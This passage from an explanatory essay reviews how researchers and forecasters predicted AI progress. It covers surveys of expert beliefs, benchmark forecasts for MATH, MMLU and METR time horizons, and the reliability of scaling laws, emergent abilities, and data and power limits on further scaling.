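Some of the gap could come from the method. Michael and colleagues counted each range as its midpoint, so people with no idea, whether they chose the middle range or guessed at random, would pull the average towards 50 per cent. But this can't explain the gap for older approaches. Half of the respondents agreed that explicit linguistic structure, such as a representation of grammar, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51 per cent said the same of strong assumptions designed by experts. The predictions were at least 12 percentage points too low, which put them further from 50 per cent than the real answers. It seems that researchers really did overestimate their colleagues' belief in scale and underestimate their belief in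 linguistics.

Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion of large models may not have reflected the field's views. Their survey sample wasn't fully representative either. Americans made up 58 per cent of respondents but only 35 per cent of the Association for Computational Linguistics' members, and 37 per cent of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

Anyone who could think of one important problem that scaling would not solve should have disagreed with the statement, so the 83 per cent who disagreed may still have expected a lot from larger models. In the same survey, 57 per cent agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence, and 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could in some non-trivial sense understand language. The survey is better evidence of what researchers thought their colleagues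 believed. They misjudged those beliefs badly in 2022, so their later memories of what "everyone" thought deserve even less trust.

### Forecasts for MATH and MMLU

The survey did not cover how well a model would do on a particular test by a particular date, but Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had commissioned forecasts of this kind in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score that any system would reach on four tests by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One of the tests, MATH, consists of competition problems without multiple-choice answers, and the best score at the time was 6.9 per cent. Steinhardt (2022) reported the results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

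| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Classifying images altered to fool the network | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The forecasters had given very low probabilities to scores as high as the two language results. They hadn't expected a score above 50 per cent on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic.

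The MATH result depended heavily on the deadline, however. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7 to 50.3 per cent on the day the forecasts closed. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been slightly too high. Minerva had also trained on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, so the surprise was partly that somebody had built a model for this purpose. Even a perfect forecast of the loss of ordinary language models would not have predicted this.

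The platform also limited how wide a range the forecasters could give. Eli Lifland, one of them, thought this might explain his miss on MMLU, but said that the MATH result would very probably have been outside his range anyway. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a forecast without such limits. The group gave only about a one in four chance of a MATH score above 50.3 per cent by 2026.

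Some forecasters adjusted quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his predictions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH record, 69.6 per cent, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU record at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was slightly more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU result.

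The 69.6 per cent result also counts against nost's forecast that little would come of abstract reasoning. But a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics produced it, so it doesn't show what a larger model would have achieved through next-token prediction alone.

### Whether experts still expect too little

Forecasters made similar errors in a larger tournament in 2022, which included AI specialists and superforecasters (generalists with strong records of prediction). In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55 per cent, which models passed in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test, superforecasters most of all.

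In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader commented below the post that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The forecast for 2026 was equivalent to solving about two, so a difference of three problems accounted for the four-year error.

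In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model could complete 80 per cent of the time, as estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed. This was more than four fifths of the predicted rise, with over seven months of the year left.

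Other forecasters have done better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the combined forecasts in a survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Anyone could take the survey, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes it as partly a way to track a scenario of very rapid progress, so it may have attracted people who expected a lot. Earlier forecasters may even have expected progress too soon. A 2023 analysis published by Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 review of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

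Low benchmark forecasts also don't show whether the panel's long-range forecasts are too slow. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with 2050 as the median year if that happens. To meet the definition, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than solving five programming problems.

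### Who would pay for the next model

Scaling laws don't predict how much compute organisations will buy, and in *The Scaling Hypothesis* Branwen considered it unlikely that GPT-3 would persuade many of them to follow OpenAI. Branwen thought that large language models could have worked earlier if somebody had been willing to risk a few million dollars on one. The essay described DeepMind as believing that general intelligence needed the right algorithms, invented piece by piece. It also noted in October 2020 that nobody besides OpenAI had yet built an ordinary language model with more than 17 billion parameters.

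By 2022 DeepMind had published results for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Branwen had been right to expect further gains from scale but wrong about who would pursue them. *State of AI Report*, an annual review, was instead too early when it predicted in 2023 that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. Its *Predictions* counts this as a miss after one year but says that it later came true.

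### Hindsight and chosen quotations

Branwen calls the rise of large networks "easily predicted" for anyone who had "listened to the right people". The essay's best example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast in 1998 that affordable computers would rival the human brain in the 2020s. But in 1998 nobody could have known that Moravec was one of the right people. Judging how predictable the outcome was would require a fair sample of forecasts from that year, including those that backed other methods or gave other dates. The essay's account of the sceptics has the same problem, because it describes their views in general terms without counting how many experts held them.

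An old web page may also include text added later. Branwen asks in the essay whether GPT-3 will start an arms race, and an editor's note from October 2025 at the end of the original paragraph reads "Roughly, yes". This note and nost's corrections are dated; without the dates, a reader could easily mistake a later judgement for an early prediction.

An accurate quotation can still mislead if the speaker wasn't trying to forecast carefully. In 2022 Steinhardt guessed, partly from what colleagues had told him, that the typical machine learning researcher would have predicted progress on the MATH benchmark less accurately than the paid forecasters. A year later he found that the AI experts in the tournament had done better than the superforecasters. He suspected that the experts who entered were better than average, and that people try harder when they have to write down numbers and might win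 money than when they are chatting in a hallway.

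## Forecasting the abilities of large models from scaling trends

A scaling law predicts a larger model's loss from its compute and data. To forecast what the model will be able to do, a developer must then estimate which test scores go with that loss and what useful work goes with those scores. The evidence that such predictions are reliable is good for loss, mixed for test scores and thin for useful work.

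### From compute to loss

Nobody had published a scaling law for transformer language models when OpenAI introduced its four GPT-2 models in 2019, so forecasters could see a trend in the results but had no prediction to test. GPT-3 was the first large test. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The models had between 12 and 96 layers. The team chose their shapes to suit the hardware, since Kaplan and colleagues had found that shape made little difference. With six tiny models added to the plot, the power law relating loss to training compute continued for two more orders of magnitude with "only a slight (if any) departure".

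Brown and colleagues don't say how far the results departed from the trend, and even a small departure can matter. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a loss 1 per cent above the trend is what one would expect from a run with 18 per cent less compute. The test also wasn't independent, because Kaplan worked on both papers. The GPT-3 paper compares the results with the trend but doesn't report a numerical forecast made in advance.

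Gopher fitted its trend less well. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but on many datasets the 280-billion-parameter Gopher clearly missed it. The paper suggests that either Gopher had trained on too little text or the trend stops being a power law at that size. The miss is unsurprising under the refitted Chinchilla formula, which for 300 billion tokens gives losses of 2.43 nats at 417 million parameters, 2.13 at 7.1 billion and 2.00 at 280 billion. A straight line through the first two would predict 1.79 for Gopher, which is below the formula's irreducible loss. Because all the models trained on the same amount of text, increasing their size could remove only part of the loss.

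OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast over a much longer range. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company predicted its final loss from runs that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted

loss = a × C^b + c,

where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. The test text was OpenAI's own program code, which it had kept out of the training data. According to the report, the fitted curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

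The constant c matters a great deal when extrapolating this far. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives losses of 3.44 and 2.53 nats for models of 100 million and 1 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. A power law without c, drawn through these two points and extended to 10,000 times the compute of the larger model, gives a loss of 1.37 nats, while the formula gives 1.96.

Readers have to take most of the GPT-4 result on trust. The report omits the model's size, training compute and data, and its plot shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders also can't check when OpenAI made the forecast or whether it made others that failed. The GPT-3 result also comes from the developer, but that paper gives the size, shape and number of training tokens of every main model.

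A small error in the exponent also causes a larger error in the predicted loss the further the trend is extrapolated. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.050 to their results and calculated one of about 0.054 from another of their formulas. They considered the agreement excellent. Across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, however, the two exponents give losses that differ by almost 4 per cent, which is roughly the reduction in loss from doubling compute.

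### How cheap the smaller runs can be

Forecasts are most useful when the training runs behind them need little compute. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. The outcome depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings. With four randomly chosen combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

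Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Someone who tries four settings has about a 28 per cent chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73 per cent chance with the larger. Small models therefore tend to look worse than they are, which makes the fitted scaling trend too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

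In these experiments, lowering the step size towards the end of each run cut the squared error of the forecast by 98 per cent, while the method of counting parameters mattered little. This does not necessarily conflict with the explanations of the Kaplan–Chinchilla disagreement in which parameter counting played a large role, because those concerned how best to divide compute between size and data, whereas this study measured how well the fitted law predicted loss.

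The 2026 study warns that extrapolation compounds small errors even after thorough tuning. It recommends using small experiments mainly for qualitative questions, such as where to place the normalisation step, which had once taken the field years to settle. In its small-scale experiments, normalising before each sub-layer worked better as models grew.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Test scores need not improve smoothly with scale, even when loss does. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Models score no better than guessing up to some size, then improve sharply. The paper reports these sharp improvements at several different model sizes.

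| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU exam questions, all 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU exam questions, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
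| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The threshold for an ability can vary between models. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 improved at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. Wei and colleagues point out that better data or training can lower a threshold.

The last row shows how a model's failure at one size can be mistaken for a limit of its architecture. With 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context when it saw a single example. Brown and colleagues thought the cause might be its design, in which each position can use only earlier text, or its training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But PaLM, which also reads only earlier text, did better than guessing once it was large enough.

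Some techniques help only large models. Asking LaMDA to write out its reasoning before answering improved its results on mathematical word problems only when training compute reached around 10^23 FLOP. A researcher who tested the technique only on small models would have had good reason to abandon it.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

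accuracy = p^10, with p = e^(−loss).

The loss here is the loss per token on the correct answer.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token (nats) | Average number of tokens right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% |

If a ten-token answer scores only when every token is right, and errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 gets three more tokens right on average but raises the score by only about 11 percentage points. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 adds fewer than two correct tokens but about 80 points. A short test makes the rise look even more sudden, because a model that gets 0.1 per cent of whole answers right will score zero on 100 questions about nine times in ten.

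Errors are not independent. If a model tends to get either a whole answer right or most of it wrong, p^10 underestimates its score. If the ten tokens were always right or wrong together, a per-token accuracy of 0.80 would give a score of 80 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false but show that the formula matches the general shape of the published jumps.

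"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Performance improved smoothly with size when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to give the right answer. Even the smallest model did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring once more test questions were generated.

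"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined cases of emergence that other researchers had labelled by hand in BIG-Bench. More than 92 per cent of these cases used one of two measures, exact match with the right answer or choosing the right option from a list. This figure would be stronger evidence if the paper also gave the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those measures. More directly, the paper rescored tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump, using the squared error of the model's probabilities, known as the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

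### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden gains, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they couldn't use this improvement to predict the size at which scores would rise. They also argued that a lack of partial credit can't be the whole explanation, since jumps occur in classification tasks, where an answer has no intermediate steps.

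Later work found sudden improvements with continuous measures too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, during training. It measured accuracy, the probability given to the right option and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain value.

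A jump in ability between two model sizes could also be partly luck, because large models are usually trained only once at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained identical models to add numbers, starting from different random values, and tested them on numbers of other lengths. The results fell into separate clusters, even when the researchers measured the loss on the hardest token of each answer instead of counting exact matches.

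The size of change that counts as a jump is also open to dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the total rise in score by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5. This is below Schaeffer and colleagues' threshold for emergence, although the last step looks like an obvious jump.

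For a forecaster, whether the smaller models gave any warning matters more than whether a curve is truly discontinuous. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that some published jumps rest on about five models spread over several orders of magnitude. With many more models, the same tasks showed smooth S-shaped curves. The paper's method could often predict where a curve would start to climb using only models that scored slightly above chance, which gives some warning, but only after improvement has begun.

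*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have seen sharp changes in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during a single training run.

### Whether loss predicts test scores

Even gradual improvement can be hard to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task performance to loss. On 18 of them (39 per cent), performance followed a predictable linear trend after a standard transformation of the loss. On the rest, it was noisy, got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped or showed no trend.

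The choice of held-out text could reverse a conclusion. The study compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their ability to answer questions in a conversation. RedPajama seemed the better training text when the researchers measured the loss on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer programs. Details of the test also affected the results. On one set of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one research group's results but improved steadily in another's. The groups had used different models, and the first had offered fewer answer choices.

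Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stays the same. The 2026 study of small-scale experiments cites evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This is compatible with the irregular tasks, because two models with a loss of 2.0 may score alike even if nobody can yet predict the score at a loss of 1.9.

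*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict a language model's future scores from its earlier scores and its probabilities for individual tokens. The paper argues against using average loss at all. The usual method fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to score, which assumes that this one number contains all the relevant information.

### Predicting scores directly from compute

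Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, avoid the loss altogether. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters they fitted

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α,

where C is training compute, and A and α depend on the test. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.

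Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of a model's accuracy. An accuracy of 4 per cent would then rise to 20, 45, 67 and 82 per cent with successive increases. The gains are 16, 25, 22 and 15 percentage points, so the accuracy curve first steepens and then flattens, even though the negative logarithm follows a power law in compute.

The fit used runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 tests was 2.0 percentage points, with 0.5 for science questions and 5.6 for the mathematical word problems of GSM8K. Predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss was less accurate, because the errors of the two steps compound.

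This result does not necessarily contradict the 39 per cent figure, because the two studies addressed different questions. Krajewski and colleagues used one consistent training procedure and 12 popular tests, and fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. This cutoff excludes the flat part of the curve before a sudden gain, where forecasting is hardest.

OpenAI had made a similar choice for GPT-4. Besides the loss, the company predicted GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report plots only the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.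 The company forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which differs from the share of problems solved. Two problems with pass rates of 90 and 10 per cent have an ordinary average of 50 per cent, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 30 per cent.

The format of a test can also matter more than a large difference in size. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. In 2020, other researchers noted that doubling the size of a model had improved the record by only 1.5 per cent, and argued that expanding hardware and data was "not the path forward". The record was then 68.0 per cent, held by a model with 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 reached 76.2 per cent with no examples and 86.4 per cent when Brown and colleagues presented the test as filling in a blank, with several solved examples. With that format, even their 2.7-billion-parameter model beat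 the old record. But the same format lowered the score of their smallest model by almost 20 points, so the scaling curve for this test depends on the format used.

Forecasters outside the laboratories have to use results from many developers. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each of six tests, they used earlier models to estimate a ceiling, the score that nearly all models with a given amount of pretraining compute stay under, and then checked it on later models. On four tests, the share of later models under the ceiling was within 2 per cent of the intended share. In mathematics, the ceiling for a given amount of pretraining compute rose every year, so one fitted to earlier models would have underestimated later ones.

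### From test scores to useful work

A high score on short questions doesn't show that a model can complete a project. METR's time horizons, which estimate how long a task a model can complete, come closer to measuring that ability. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 has the same rate on tasks that take 214 minutes. By May 2026, METR had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

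It couldn't be more precise because it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A correction in March 2026 also lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. But the choice of trend matters much more. In the January table, the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards and every 196 days since 2019. Over a year, the faster trend multiplies the horizon by 17 and the slower one by 3.6. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of about four months, which is for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, gives a factor of about 8.

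Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the horizons of seven models on METR's old and new sets of tasks. When one model's horizon was twice another's on the old set, it was typically 2.3 times the other's on the new set. Combining old and new values in one series would therefore make progress look faster than it does on either set alone. With only seven models, this ratio is uncertain, and its confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 2.6.

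Most employers also need a success rate well above half. If a project consists of five such tasks and one failure spoils it, the model completes the project about 3 per cent of the time. In practice people can check the work and try again, so a model's usefulness depends on how much effort checking takes. Field experiments could measure this, but of the 71 measurements Costa collected, only four came from field experiments and 52 came from METR's horizon programme.

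Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities by combining scores from many tests on one scale. On this index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 (March 2023), GPT-5 scored 150 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 (September 2026). The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This steady rise makes the index easy to extrapolate, but a one-point gain does not correspond to a fixed change in the work a model can do. An employer could have an accurate forecast that a model will score 180 and still be unsure which jobs it could do.

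### Why these trends are not scaling laws

The researchers in the Kaplan and Hoffmann experiments chose the model size and data and kept most other factors constant. METR and Epoch AI measure finished products, which differ in size and data but also in algorithms, reinforcement learning (further training that rewards successful answers) and how much computation the model may use while working on a task.

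In 2023, OpenAI attributed GPT-4's exam results mainly to its initial training on text, because the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the content of the training text had changed as well as the scale. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on GSM8K, up from 57 per cent for GPT-3.5, after OpenAI included part of that test's practice set in the training text.

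By 2025, training compute was a much poorer predictor of ability. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still set a new record on the Capabilities Index, although a forecast based on training compute alone would have ranked it below GPT-4.5.

Using more computation when a model runs can raise its scores without changing the model. Krajewski and colleagues measured how often at least one of several attempts at a programming problem succeeded. Success rose with the number of attempts, and it rose more for models trained with more compute. Their formula relating success to attempts and training compute had an average error of 2.8 percentage points on held-out results. A benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the number of attempts or tokens allowed.

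Hardly any data exists for fitting horizons to training compute, which would be the obvious solution. Costa's audit of 62 systems up to August 2026 has compute estimates for only 8 of the 27 closed models, and for none of those released in 2026. It has estimates for all 35 open models, but none of them has a METR horizon. Only seven systems have both. The sample is selective and someone may publish an estimate later, but for now nobody can use this record to test whether compute still predicts the abilities of the leading models.

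### Limits on data, cost and power

Researchers who expect further gains from pretraining can point out that earlier predictions that scaling was finished, such as the one about LAMBADA, were wrong. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports discussions in which one participant thought the growth of ability with size "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", and several expected it to continue well beyond GPT-3. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives them some support, since each hundredfold increase in compute reduces the part of the loss above the irreducible level by the same proportion.

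The formula also shows why others expect less from further scaling. Increasing a model from one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens to ten times as many of each would lower the loss by only about 0.03 nats, from 1.88 to 1.84. Whether that is worth the money depends on which predictions improve, and the formula gives only the average loss across all of them. Both models are also far larger than any used to fit the formula.

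The larger of these models would need 200 trillion tokens, and good text is much scarcer than raw text. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of web pages down to 570 gigabytes, about 1 per cent, or roughly 400 billion tokens. They repeated the sources they considered best, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times. A developer today can filter less strictly, repeat more text or have models write new text, but the Chinchilla formula doesn't account for any of these options.

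The 2026 study of small-scale experiments cites estimates that developers spend more on experiments than on the final training run. If reliable forecasts could replace some of these experiments, developers could afford larger final runs on the same budget.

Power can also be a limit. Training the larger model would take 6 × 10^13 × 2 × 10^14, or 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. If the hardware performs 10^12 operations per joule, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, a 100-day run would need about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre at about 0.95 gigawatts in September 2026. The developer could train for longer, use several sites or wait for more efficient chips, so this run looks difficult but possible. Another hundredfold increase in compute would need about 140 gigawatts with the same chips and schedule.

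These limits apply most directly to pretraining. Test scores and horizons could keep rising through reinforcement learning or better data after pretraining slows, as the rising ceiling in mathematics suggests. Scores and horizons could also stall while the loss keeps falling, if the remaining improvements in prediction have little to do with the tasks people care about.

### What each method can forecast

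| Method | What it forecasts | Known error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curve from smaller runs with the same training procedure | Final loss | OpenAI reports high accuracy over a 10,000-fold range of compute but gives no figure |
| Curve from loss to task performance | Scores on particular tests | A predictable line on 18 of 46 tasks |
| Curve from compute to accuracy, one training procedure | Scores on tests where models already beat guessing | 2.0 points on average and 5.6 at worst, for up to 6.7 times the compute |
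| Ceiling fitted to many developers' models | The best scores to expect from a given amount of pretraining compute | Coverage within 2 per cent on four of six tests; too low in mathematics |
| Trend in METR's horizons over time | Length of task completed half the time | Growth in one year of between 3.6 and 17 times, depending on the trend chosen |

The most accurate score forecasts cover only a 6.7-fold increase in training compute. That is about 16 months of growth at 4.1-fold a year, the estimate Gundlach and colleagues used for notable models. OpenAI's forecast covered a 10,000-fold increase, or six and a half years at the same pace, but it predicted the loss on program code rather than a score, and OpenAI held the training procedure constant.
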